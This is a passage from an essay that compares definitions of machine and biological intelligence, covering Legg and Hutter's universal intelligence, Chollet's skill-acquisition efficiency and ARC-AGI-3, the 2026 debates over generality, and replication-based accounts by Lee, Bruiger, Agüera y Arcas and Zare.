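| Chess | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The specialist scores 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.125 = 0.2, and the generalist scores 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.025 = 0.675. The specialist's perfect chess adds only 0.125 because chess is the most complex of the three.

Legg and Hutter reach a similar conclusion about Deep Blue. They compare it with a very simple learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats that action. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in a great many environments where Deep Blue can do nothing. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights them by simplicity, and picks the action with the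 greatest expected reward. Legg and Hutter are unsure how highly humans would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing the human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score as well as humans.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment. One could estimate it by generating random environments and testing an agent in each. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the original measure as only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

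### The choice of reference machine

The toy result could reverse, with no change to either agent, if the reference machine had a built-in chess command. Chess might then take 1 bit, the left-button game 2 and the alternating game 3, so the specialist would score 0.5375 and the generalist 0.425.

In 2006, Legg and Hutter wrote in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that one can simply pick a machine and fix it. They relied on the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by using a translation program, so changing machines lengthens the shortest program for an environment by at most the length of that translation program. But the weights are powers of two, so ten extra bits make an environment's weight 1,024 times smaller. By 2007, Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can alter the relative intelligence of agents,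 though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) shows how large the effect can be. It describes a machine on which the one-digit program "1" runs any chosen environment, and every other working program has to begin with a long string of zeros. With ten zeros, the other programs together contribute at most 1/1,024 to the score, while the favoured environment contributes half its reward. If that environment is chess, an agent that always wins scores at least 0.5 and no agent can score more than about 0.501, so Deep Blue would be close to the most intelligent agent possible.

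Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, extended the problem to AIXI, which uses its own reference machine to decide what to expect. They chose a machine that gives heavy weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some arbitrary policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. An agent that follows the policy never gets evidence against this environment, because it looks the same as the ordinary one until the agent deviates. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. If the policy predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, AIXI does worse than random guessing.

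AIXI built on one reference machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum when it is scored on another. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" unless somebody finds a natural reference machine.

Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine, and Hibbard mentions the same idea, choosing the machine with the fewest states, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). This would stop people from rigging the measure, but would not show that the resulting weights are right. Another proposal is to allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine. Leike points out in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that this only moves the choice to the standard machine.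 The requirement might also fail to exclude machines that make AIXI obey a fixed policy under threat of punishment. By Leike and Hutter's figures, such a machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, even if AIXI will obey until its expected reward falls below a thousandth of the maximum.

AIXI is easier to fix than the measure. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a time as if it were true. An agent that explores can discover that a threat was empty, but scoring the agent still requires someone to choose the weights.

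Ranking one agent above another only when it does at least as well in every environment and better in some avoids the need for weights, but Leike and Hutter proved that this partial ordering ranks no agent above any other when applied to all computable environments. For any agent that seems worse than another, some computable environment rewards exactly what the seemingly worse agent does at the point where the two first differ. A partial ordering is therefore useful only if one first restricts the environments that count. Yudkowsky, who fell back on such an ordering, does this by limiting his definition to environments with stable laws.

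### No-free-lunch theorems

Giving every problem equal weight may look neutral, but it makes measurement impossible because every method would then do equally well on average. Wolpert and Macready proved this in 1997 as the no-free-lunch theorem. For example, there are eight possible sequences of three binary digits. Somebody who guesses the digits one at a time will average 1.5 correct guesses over the eight, whether they always repeat the last digit, always switch, or follow any other rule. After any beginning, the next digit is 0 in half of the remaining sequences and 1 in the other half.

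Hibbard proved a similar result for a finite version of universal intelligence, in which environments have a limited number of states and never return to an earlier one. For each environment that gives a certain reward at some point, there is another that differs only in the reward it gives at that point. If the two have equal weight, an agent gains nothing by learning what produced reward before, and every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

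A learner can therefore beat chance only by making assumptions about the problems it will meet, and a measure can distinguish good learners from bad ones only if it gives more weight to problems where some assumptions help. The theorems still allow one system to beat another on every problem that people, or anything else in our universe, actually face. They also do not refute universal intelligence, which weights problems very unequally. They do show that the measure can rank learners only because of those weights, which is why the choice of reference machine matters so much.

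### How universal intelligence differs from optimisation

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence leaves out the efficient use of resources, which Yudkowsky's requires. They argue that if reality imposes resource limits, a definition doesn't need to include them, and if it doesn't, including them would be wrong. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. Under Yudkowsky's definition, the rat would be more intelligent, other things being equal. Ordinary usage probably supports Legg and Hutter, though an engineer would have good reason to study the rat's brain. Legg and Hutter's measure does reward learning efficiently from observations, because an agent that learns slowly misses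 rewards while it learns.

Another difference is that optimisation power measures how rare an outcome is, while universal intelligence adds up rewards. Legg and Hutter describe a complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. This adds the same amount to every agent's score, Υ, even if the agent acts at random. Success there would count for zero bits of optimisation power. Where good results are rare, raising the reward from 0.98 to 0.99 might be a one-in-a-million achievement, but it would hardly affect Υ.

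The two accounts also treat goals differently. Yudkowsky's formula ranks outcomes by a preference ordering, which may be the agent's own. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment sets the goal, which is always to maximise reward, so a brilliant agent that cared only about mathematics and ignored the reward signal would score badly. Finally, Legg and Hutter count every computable environment, however unlike our world, and give an explicit rule for weighting them, whereas Yudkowsky restricts the range and gives no weighting rule.

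### Skill-acquisition efficiency

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) objects to measuring success without considering how the system achieved it. If an engineer solves a puzzle and writes the solution into a program, the program can solve the puzzle, but only the engineer has shown any intelligence. Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper of a written proof. People once assumed that a machine would need planning, learning and other general abilities to play chess well, because humans use them. Deep Blue's builders made a machine that played well without most of these abilities, and they learned little about human thought.

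A developer can give a program skill through built-in knowledge, as in Deep Blue, or through training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations with good responses and handles a new situation by using the response to the most similar one stored. With unlimited data it could master any video game, yet it would be no better at handling anything unlike its examples. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, non-champion players had found ways to beat it reliably.

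Chollet emphasises generalisation, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and distinguishes degrees of it. A program that recognises cats in new photographs generalises locally, a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen generalises broadly, and humans can take on entirely new kinds of task. The situations should also be new to the system's developers, whose foresight may otherwise explain the system's success.

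Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. In his formal version, the system practises a task and produces a "skill program", which then faces new situations without further help. Let *S* be the shortest program that performs the task to the required standard, H(*S*) its length in bits, and H(*S* | *x*) the length of the shortest program that produces *S* with the help of *x*. Then:

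priors = [H(*S*) − H(*S* | initial system)] ÷ H(*S*)

experience = Σ [H(*S* | current system) − H(*S* | current system, new data)] ÷ H(*S*), summed over the steps of training

generalisation difficulty = H(*S* | initial system, *T*) ÷ H(*S*)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system has at the start. Experience is the relevant information in training that is new to the system at each step, so noise and repetition of what it has already learnt don't count. *T* is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training, and generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that neither *T* nor the initial system provides. The scope is the set of tasks that somebody values and that the system can learn to perform well enough.

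The intelligence of a system over its scope is then:

average over tasks of [value × required skill × expected value of (generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience))]

The expected value is taken over the possible courses of training, and those that don't lead to the required skill count as zero. Suppose the solution to a task is 100 bits long, two systems start with 20 of those bits, and generalisation difficulty is 0.4 for both. The first system learns from 40 bits of relevant experience, so its ratio is 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67. The second is slower and needs the same information twice, which makes 80 bits, so its ratio is 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4. A system with the whole solution built in has a generalisation difficulty of zero, so its ratio is also zero, however well it performs.

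Chollet treats simplicity differently from Legg and Hutter. Suppose a program has to label points on a line, and learns in training that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. The rule "true if greater than zero" is short and fits both examples, but fails if −0.1 turns out to be true. A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one labels that point correctly. Chollet concludes that preparing for the unexpected means keeping information that has not yet been useful. The example shows why the shortest adequate program is not always the most adaptable, though a single case does not refute Occam's razor, which concerns what to expect on average.

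Chollet also rejects a universal scale of intelligence. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, although human bodies evolved in much narrower conditions, but no one could survive unaided on Venus. Human thinking is also broad but limited. People find short routes through a small set of points almost perfectly, but do worse than a very simple rule when asked for the longest route. Chollet therefore measures intelligence over tasks that matter to humans, and admits that the values assigned to them are subjective.

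His formula has some of the same technical problems as Υ. Nobody can calculate its program lengths exactly, and they depend on a reference machine, although dividing by H(*S*) makes an added constant unimportant when solutions are long. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises a more general doubt, accepting that efficient skill acquisition is a sign of intelligence but doubting that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. Chollet could largely agree, since he offers a useful measure and not the "one true" definition. But leaving out present ability is a real drawback. A surgeon who could learn nothing new would still be very good at steering operations towards success, and only Chollet's definition would not count this as intelligence.

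Chollet shares Yudkowsky's interest in breadth and efficiency, but measures efficiency differently. Yudkowsky compares a system's results with the computation, time and materials it uses, whereas Chollet compares the skills a system acquires with the information it uses to acquire them. Chollet's formula therefore contains no term for computing time. He would rate a system very highly if it learnt from very few examples but used an enormous amount of computation, while Yudkowsky might rate the same system poorly.

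The three definitions rate a gigantic table of stored answers differently. Leike and Hutter note that an agent could score almost as well as AIXI by memorising what AIXI would do for a sufficiently long time, so the table has very high universal intelligence. Yudkowsky would mark it down for its enormous memory, and Chollet would treat the answers as priors and give it no credit.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's 2019 paper also described how his definition should be tested. Neither the system nor its developers should know the tasks beforehand, and the tasks should require only knowledge that humans are probably born with, such as object persistence, the pursuit of goals, and basic number and geometry. He built the ARC benchmark, a set of grid puzzles, on these principles. He thought at the time that deep learning could generalise only locally, but left open the possibility that later methods might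 do better.

The ARC Prize Foundation released the third version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve.

A high score on such a test is evidence that a system can cope with unfamiliar tasks, but it does not show how intelligent the system is in Chollet's sense. The score corresponds to skill, and his formula also divides by priors and experience, which the score does not measure. Two systems may get the same score because one learns more efficiently and the other started with more knowledge of similar puzzles.

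The software around a model, called a harness, raises the same question. It passes observations to the model, manages the model's memory and carries out its actions. The harness can contain part of its designers' solution to a task, so the model's score depends partly on it.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) accept this as a consequence of testing whole systems. They compare it to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They still prefer to test the whole system, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and people will use the parts together.

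### Disputes over generality in 2026

Burnell and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind that includes Legg, propose testing ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and comparing each result with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile could show, for example, that a system beats 99 per cent of these adults at reasoning but only 30 per cent at learning. This is much easier to carry out than Legg and Hutter's sum over computable environments, but it makes humans the standard, which the older measure was meant to avoid.

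In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that some such standard is unavoidable. He defines generality relative to a family of tasks, the probability of meeting each one, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. Without these, he argues, the claim that a system is generally intelligent is undefined rather than false. A family that includes every task anyone can pose contains some that provably no program can solve, and whoever chooses a narrower family has largely defined generality by that choice.

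Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution of tasks can destroy generality. If the change is only in how often each task occurs, a system can lose its generality even though its success rate barely falls. Suppose that a system must succeed on 95 per cent of tasks to count as general, and does so exactly. Shifting a tenth of a percentage point of probability from tasks it can do to tasks it can't would lower its success rate to 94.9 per cent, just below the threshold. Slightly altering every task at once, such as by rewording them all, is more serious, because a brittle system might then fail most of them.

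Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) and propose giving up generality as a goal. They argue that humans seem general only because they cannot see what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary chess programs play far better, so in their view he is good at chess only by human standards. They want AI that can learn to surpass humans at any important task humans perform, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure such AI by how quickly it adapts.

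Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this line of argument confuses general with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so they can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is correct, but most possible problems matter to no one, so Hassabis and Musk can still argue that humans can learn to solve an unusually large share of the ones that matter.

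Goldfeder and colleagues also use a no-free-lunch theorem to argue that universal intelligence is infeasible, and they argue that a system with finite energy could devote almost none of it to each of infinitely many tasks. Neither argument works against Legg and Hutter's measure, because it weights environments unequally and, as Hibbard observed, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of any score. A measure can also be useful even if no real system comes near its maximum.

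They object that Chollet calls human intelligence general "in a limited sense", which they regard as a contradiction. This is a dispute about a word, because he agrees that human abilities are specialised. Their own goal is close to his definition, but with "important" replacing his task values and speed of adaptation replacing his efficiency. Their stronger argument is that a system built for one task can usually outperform an equally large system that has to cover many. But this favours specialisation only when the task is known in advance. The ability to specialise quickly in new tasks is itself a broad ability, and much the same one that Yudkowsky had in mind when he contrasted humans with beavers and bees.

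### Applying the two definitions to the test cases

Legg and Hutter give the first verdict on Deep Blue themselves, and Chollet's description of the program as a system of built-in knowledge implies the second. The remaining entries apply their definitions to cases they did not score.

| Case | Universal intelligence | Skill-acquisition efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Very low, because chess has little weight and it can do nothing else | Close to zero, because its builders supplied the skill |
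| Beaver | Low, but probably above Deep Blue, because it can learn simple regularities | Low, because its dam-building is largely innate and only what it learns counts |
| Natural selection | Possibly considerable if a lineage counts as an agent, though slow learning loses reward | Very low, because it needs immense experience for each new design |
| Bacterium | Very low, because it exploits only a few simple regularities | Close to zero, because it inherits nearly all its responses |
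| Virus | About as low as an agent acting at random | Zero, because an individual virus learns nothing |
| Language-model agent | Probably the highest of the six, though nobody can calculate it | Substantial if it masters new tasks from a few examples, much lower if its training data count as experience |

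## Intelligence as a product of self-replicating systems under stress

Each of the definitions so far needs somebody to choose what counts as success. Yudkowsky's formula accepts any preference ordering, Legg and Hutter's tester decides what to reward, and Chollet admits that the task values in his formula are subjective. Biological accounts are meant to avoid this choice. An organism has to find energy, repair damage and escape predators whether or not anybody is testing it, and a lineage that fails dies out. On these accounts, survival and reproduction are the problems that intelligence originally solved, and they still determine what counts as a solution.

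The phrase "self-replicating systems under stress" describes this family of views, but its proponents don't share it as a slogan. Some emphasise copying, others self-maintenance or prediction, and they disagree about whether a machine could qualify. *What Intelligence Actually Is*, a post by the blogger athinkerinnature, comes closest to this wording. It counts a system as intelligent to the degree that its adaptation keeps it viable under the pressures it actually meets. The post argues for this identity claim from the origin claim, reasoning that because life has faced such pressures for four billion years, coping with them is what intelligence is. But a trait's origin doesn't settle what the trait is. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any animal used them to fly, and that doesn't make a wing a kind of insulation.

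### How selection could produce intelligence

*How Could Future AI Help Tackle Global Complex Problems?* similarly claims that all natural intelligence evolved because organisms had to survive and reproduce better than their competitors, and that it is most useful where threats are common, resources are scarce or competition is intense.

The process begins with occasional copying errors. Where food or space is limited, some copies die before they reproduce, and the variants that cope slightly better leave more descendants. If two variants start with equal numbers and one leaves 1 per cent more descendants in each of 1,000 generations, it will end up outnumbering the other by about 21,000 to one.

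Most such advantages have nothing to do with intelligence. An animal may gain as much from sharper teeth, better camouflage or a more efficient metabolism. Intelligence helps the animal make better decisions about when and how to use its physical abilities, and those decisions require information.

A hypothetical example shows when sensing benefits a cell. Suppose a cell can swim left or right, and food containing 10 units of energy lies on one side. If the food is equally often on either side, a cell that always swims left gets 5 units on average. A cell whose sensor finds the food nine times out of ten gets 9, or 7 after subtracting the 2 units the sensor uses. But if the food is on the left 95 per cent of the time, a cell that always swims left gets 9.5 units on average, which is more than it would get with the sensor.

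Memory helps an organism when one signal is not enough to act on. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Defining intelligence* (2023), a report of a talk by the neuroscientist Daeyeol Lee, gives the example of the Venus flytrap, which closes only after counting the electrical impulses set off by its prey. A plant that closed at the first touch would waste energy on raindrops. Prediction helps even before there is a signal, because an animal that expects a lion at the waterhole can stay away.

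Learning lets these predictions change within a lifetime. The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (2021), a review of Lee's book, describes two nested loops. In the slow outer loop, mutation and selection change bodies and fixed responses over many generations. In the fast inner loop, an animal with a brain repeats actions that brought rewards. A plant that turns towards the light relies only on the outer loop, while a crow that finds a new source of food can change its habits the same day.

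However, more stress does not always produce more intelligence. *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (Bruiger, 2021) points out that selection in stable conditions favours automatic, specialised behaviour, which is reliable and efficient. A general ability to solve problems requires brain tissue that uses a lot of energy, and it is useful only when conditions keep changing. Heavy predation may even prevent this ability from evolving, since an animal that will probably die young gains little from a large brain that takes years to grow and educate. Bruiger suggests that only species with fairly low predation had the opportunity to evolve such a brain. The claim that intelligence arises from stress is therefore more accurate if "stress" means hazards that vary, give some warning, and leave enough survivors for better decisions to make a difference.

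### Lee's case for requiring life

Lee, of Johns Hopkins University, traces intelligence from self-replicating RNA to animals, people and computers in *Birth of Intelligence* (2020). He defines it as the capacity of living things to solve complex problems in many kinds of environment in order to replicate themselves. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, except that it refers to life and replication. Lee adds these because he thinks nothing otherwise determines which problems matter or which solutions are good. If replication is the purpose, observers can compare two solutions by how much each raises the rate of replication. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Q&A* (2020), he argues that there is no objective criterion without this constraint, and says outright that "true intelligence requires life".

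Lee has a point about objectivity, since people who dispute the value that Chollet's formula gives to a task can still agree on how many offspring a fish has. But an objective measure is not necessarily the right one. Lee himself observes that an aeroplane carries heavier loads farther than a small bird, while a hummingbird copes better with changing conditions, so which flies better depends on the measure. The rate of replication is also one measure among several, so Lee needs a reason beyond objectivity to prefer it.

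His reason comes from the relationship between genes and brains, which he describes using principal-agent theory from economics. A shop owner (the principal) who cannot always be in the shop hires a manager (the agent), giving up some control in return for quicker decisions. The situation of genes is comparable, although they have no intentions. They change only between generations, so they cannot respond to this summer's drought. A brain that learns can respond, but it may pursue rewards that do not serve reproduction, as in addiction. Animals whose brains make choices that prevent reproduction leave no offspring, which keeps the rewards brains pursue roughly aligned with reproduction.

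Lee sees AI as a further agent in this chain. Engineers design it to solve problems that people choose, so he calls today's machines "surrogates of human intelligence". He compares them to a snail infected with *Leucochloridium paradoxum*, a parasitic worm. Infected snails tend to move into bright, exposed places where birds eat them. The worm needs a bird host to reproduce and the snail gains nothing, so Lee attributes the intelligence behind this behaviour to the worm. Similarly, he attributes a program's intelligence to its designers.

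One objection to the comparison is that it would also attribute a person's intelligence to their genes, since Lee says that the brain cannot replicate itself and acts as an agent for the genes. He could answer that genes and brain are parts of one organism, which does reproduce, while a program and its programmer are not. But mules are almost always sterile, and a mule solves problems about as well as the horse and donkey that produced it. If Lee counts the mule as intelligent because its ancestors reproduced, he relies on its history and not on any ability to replicate. He would then have to explain why abilities inherited from replicators count but abilities learned from their writing do not. It is also hard to credit Deep Blue's designers with all of its skill, since they could not have beaten Kasparov themselves.

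Lee accepts that people might one day create artificial life that physically replicates itself, and says that only this would be truly artificial intelligence. A program that copied itself to another server would not obviously qualify, because people would still have to manufacture the server. But a virus depends on cells in much the same way, so anyone who counts viruses as replicators needs another reason to exclude the program.

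*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* makes the narrower claim that computers cannot evolve to become humans' successors until they can replicate without any human help. One can accept this and still think a computer is intelligent.

Lee also argues that language models do not understand language. He thinks language evolved from coordination games, in which two players do best if they make the same choice, such as going to the same meeting place. In his view, something that is not alive has no self-interest, so it cannot take part in such a game. Lee assumes that only living things have interests, so this argument gives little independent support to the claim that intelligence requires life.

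### Survival and autopoiesis

Bruiger's account centres on self-maintenance. He draws on autopoiesis, or self-production, a term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system chiefly produces itself. A living cell makes the enzymes and membrane that keep its chemistry going, and that chemistry makes more enzymes and membrane. A car factory is allopoietic, because it makes something other than itself. Autopoiesis and replication usually occur together, with exceptions such as mules, which don't reproduce, and viruses, which don't maintain themselves.

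Bruiger writes, "Biologically, intelligence is the ability to survive." An autopoietic system depends on its surroundings, so events there matter to it, and he thinks a system without this dependence has only the intelligence of the people who design or use it. He therefore holds a version of both the requirement claim and the identity claim. Jaeger (2023) likewise argues that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, while algorithms work towards targets that others set.

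Bruiger believes that a definition of intelligence must be based on biology because all our models of intelligence come from organisms. If intelligence were neither a human trait nor a product of selection, he argues, we would have essentially no consistent basis for defining it, and only the laws of physics would limit what it could be. Yudkowsky's definition is a counterexample because it refers to neither humans nor selection, yet still excludes a rock, a lottery and a book of random digits.

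Bruiger also challenges the analogy with flight that Yudkowsky used to separate function from form. Bruiger argues that birds and aeroplanes share a purpose as well as aerodynamics, since people built aeroplanes to move freely from place to place, as birds do. This purpose helps to explain why aeroplanes exist, but it does not show that flying depends on it, because an aeroplane on autopilot stays in the air even if everyone aboard is unconscious.

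He admits that his definition sounds trivial, since every living thing has survived so far and so counts as intelligent. A more serious problem is that if actual survival is the measure, an animal's intelligence depends on events it could do nothing about. Most dinosaurs would have lost their intelligence when the asteroid struck, although their brains had not changed. A defender can instead measure how well an animal would survive across a range of conditions, but then somebody has to choose and weight the conditions, which is the difficulty Legg and Hutter had with environments.

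### Prediction and symbiosis in Agüera y Arcas

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, accepts the origin claim but also counts language models as intelligent. His book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) starts with the origin of life. In a 2026 interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he said he had found no good way to separate intelligence from an organism's general capacity to respond to its surroundings and keep existing. Mushrooms and bacteria have this capacity without neurons, so he sees little sense in calling them unintelligent.

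Antikythera's *Origins*, the book's first chapter, quotes Lord Kelvin's claim of 1871 that dead matter cannot come alive except under the influence of living matter. Agüera y Arcas looks for an answer in the work of the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the 1940s how a machine could build another as complex as itself. Cashin-Garbutt (2025), in *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, records his explanation of von Neumann's design, which has three parts:

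- A tape carries instructions for building both of the machines below.
- Machine A reads the tape and builds whatever it describes.
- Machine B copies the tape without carrying out its instructions.

Together they produce a new A, a new B and a new tape. They use the tape both as instructions and as something to copy, so it does not have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever. If an accident alters the tape, the offspring inherit the change, and natural selection can begin. Cells work in a similar way. Ribosomes follow genetic instructions to assemble proteins, and an enzyme called DNA polymerase copies the DNA.

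Machine A is a general-purpose computer, but a replicator need not be one. A strand of RNA that serves as the template for its own copy would replicate without being a general-purpose computer. *From Idea to Reality* explains that von Neumann wanted his machines to perform arbitrary other tasks as well as reproduce, and to become more complex over the generations until they could solve difficult problems. A general-purpose machine is a natural way to meet these requirements, which simpler replicators need not meet. Agüera y Arcas therefore goes too far in concluding that von Neumann in effect proved that a replicator has to be a general-purpose computer.

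The step from replication to intelligence does not depend on the supposed proof. A replicator in a changing environment does better if it can predict what will happen, especially when other organisms compete with it or try to eat it. Agüera y Arcas thinks brains estimate how likely different futures are, given the past and the actions open to them, and pick an action that leads to a better future. He defines intelligence as the ability to model, predict and influence one's future, in relation to other intelligences with which one forms a larger, symbiotic intelligence.

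He treats language models as evidence for this view. They learn to predict text, and he had not expected this to lead to general intelligence. In 2021, however, he found that LaMDA, an early Google model, could write short functions that were not in its training data and explain why a joke was funny. Long Now Foundation (2025) describes him as a functionalist who thinks intelligence depends on behaviour rather than material, so both living things and computers can be intelligent. He therefore rejects the requirement claim, though he says he is not sure that life and intelligence are different.

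Agüera y Arcas's position depends on how prediction relates to influence. A weather model can predict a storm accurately without affecting it. In Yudkowsky's terms, prediction adds to optimisation power only when something uses it to choose actions. Agüera y Arcas's full definition includes influence, but his argument about language models rests mainly on prediction. Running a language model as an agent partly closes this gap because the agent acts on its predictions, though it mostly influences its user's future rather than its own.

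Agüera y Arcas also thinks that competition among random variants is only half of evolution. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* reports his case for symbiogenesis, the merging of organisms into more complex ones, which the biologist Lynn Margulis made central to her account of how cells evolved. Merging gives evolution a direction that random mutation lacks, because the parts have to exist before the whole. When two organisms that process information begin to cooperate, they become in effect a parallel computer. He sees the same pattern in multicellular bodies, insect colonies and human societies, and argues that human brains grew after people began to live together, specialise and model one another's minds.

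Symbiogenesis explains why complex organisms came later than simple ones, but it does not show that merging generally produces more intelligence. Lichens, for example, are partnerships between fungi and algae or bacteria, and they have spread across the world without becoming noticeably more intelligent. The argument works better for human societies, where partners who can predict each other have more to gain from cooperating. His other evidence, from simulations in which self-copying programs arise from random code (as in Nautilus' *In the Beginning There Was Computation*), concerns the start of replication more than the growth of intelligence.

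### A proposal to cultivate machine intelligence

Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, applies this account of the origin of intelligence to engineering. Zare proposes that researchers stop training networks towards an objective and instead design an environment in which small networks have to earn their survival. The proposal, called RECLAIM, is a theoretical framework and not a working system. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) had already applied a related idea to Atari games and robotic tasks.

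In RECLAIM, each unit starts as a network of 5 to 50 nodes. It takes in data and emits outputs, which become part of the other units' surroundings. Processing data uses energy, and a unit gains energy by compressing and predicting its data well. Random mutations alter the networks. A unit persists while it has energy and dissolves when its energy reaches zero. Zare calls the units autopoietic only in the sense that their existence depends on their own activity, because they do not produce the hardware they run on.

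Zare uses an urn model described by the mathematician George Pólya to explain how identical units could come to differ. The urn starts with one red marble and one blue. Someone repeatedly draws a marble at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first marble is red, the chance of drawing red next time rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after two reds it is 3/4. Early luck therefore has lasting effects. In the same way, a unit strengthens whichever of its pathways happened to work first, and gradually specialises.

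According to Zare, units cannot exploit a flawed objective or flatter a human evaluator, because the system contains neither. Yet Zare acknowledges that the researcher still designs the energy rules. The researcher hopes that units which satisfy these rules will become intelligent, but a unit could satisfy them without becoming intelligent. It might live indefinitely on easily compressed data, much as bacteria have lived for billions of years without evolving brains. Zare tries to prevent this by having units feed on one another's outputs and compete in evolutionary arms races, but competition can also reward simpler strategies, such as parasitism.

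### Whether "emergence" explains anything

Proponents of these accounts often say that intelligence emerges. In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that calling something emergent explains nothing by itself, because learning that intelligence is an emergent product of neurons allows no new predictions about it. He suggested deleting "emergent" from such a sentence, or replacing it with "magical", and checking whether the sentence conveys any less. He also complained that if emergence means complex patterns arising from simple interactions, everything larger than a quark is emergent. He did not object to saying that one thing emerges from another if a specific model follows.

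One reader offered superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry current without resistance, as a perfect example of emergence. Yudkowsky replied that non-superconductivity is emergent too, so the word excludes nothing. Another reader disagreed, because an ordinary block of material is made of smaller pieces that do not superconduct either, so the whole has no new property. This reader is right if non-superconductivity means only the absence of superconductivity, but Yudkowsky is right if it means ordinary conduction, since no single particle conducts electricity as a wire does.

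Calling a property "emergent" therefore narrows down the kind of explanation to look for, but doesn't supply one. The term excludes properties that the parts already have, and in discussions of evolution it usually implies that nobody designed the result.

Replication-based accounts specify a mechanism, so they can be used to make predictions. Variation, inheritance and unequal survival together imply that organisms will tend to lose sense organs whose drawbacks outweigh their benefits, as many cave fish have lost their eyes. They also imply that learning will be most useful where conditions change within a lifetime. Neither prediction follows from merely calling intelligence "emergent". Yudkowsky accepts that human intelligence originated this way and does not dispute the mechanism.

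Selection is still an incomplete explanation. It explains how a useful brain spreads and how small improvements accumulate, but not which changes lead to general reasoning or how likely those changes are. Bacteria and the ancestors of humans both faced scarcity, competition and danger, with very different results. Zare predicts that analogical reasoning and intrinsic motivation will emerge from competing networks. The energy rules give a reason to expect efficient compression, but a separate argument is needed to show how that leads to reasoning by analogy. Until someone provides one, Yudkowsky's complaint applies.

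### Viruses and other successful replicators

If intelligence is skill at surviving and replicating, better replicators should be more intelligent. Viruses are a difficulty for this view because a single infected cell can release hundreds of them, yet a virus learns nothing and makes hardly any choices. A defender may reply that only living things count and that viruses are not alive. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* gives the definition that NASA uses in its search for life elsewhere, "a self-sustained chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution". Viruses evolve but do not sustain themselves, so they do not meet this definition. Lee cannot easily use this reply because he defines life as a process of self-replication.

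Bacteria meet both halves of NASA's definition. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes would have about 4.7 × 10²¹ descendants after a day if food never ran out, and no mammal comes close. Lee can avoid ranking it above mammals by using the rate of replication only to compare solutions open to the same organism. To compare species, he recommends in his book that we ask which life form replicates successfully by solving more complex problems in a broader range of environments. This is sensible, but it ranks species mostly by the complexity of the problems and the range of environments. Replication only sets the purpose, which makes the account close to cross-domain optimisation with a fixed goal.

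Adding that the replicator must be under stress does not help. Tardigrades, animals less than two millimetres long, survive drying out and freezing by curling up and almost stopping their metabolism. Few animals cope better with extreme conditions, yet this response takes very little problem-solving. Evolution can also favour the loss of abilities. Tapeworms, for example, descend from free-living worms but have no gut, because they absorb food that their host has already digested. Intelligence can also reduce replication, since people often use it to have fewer children.

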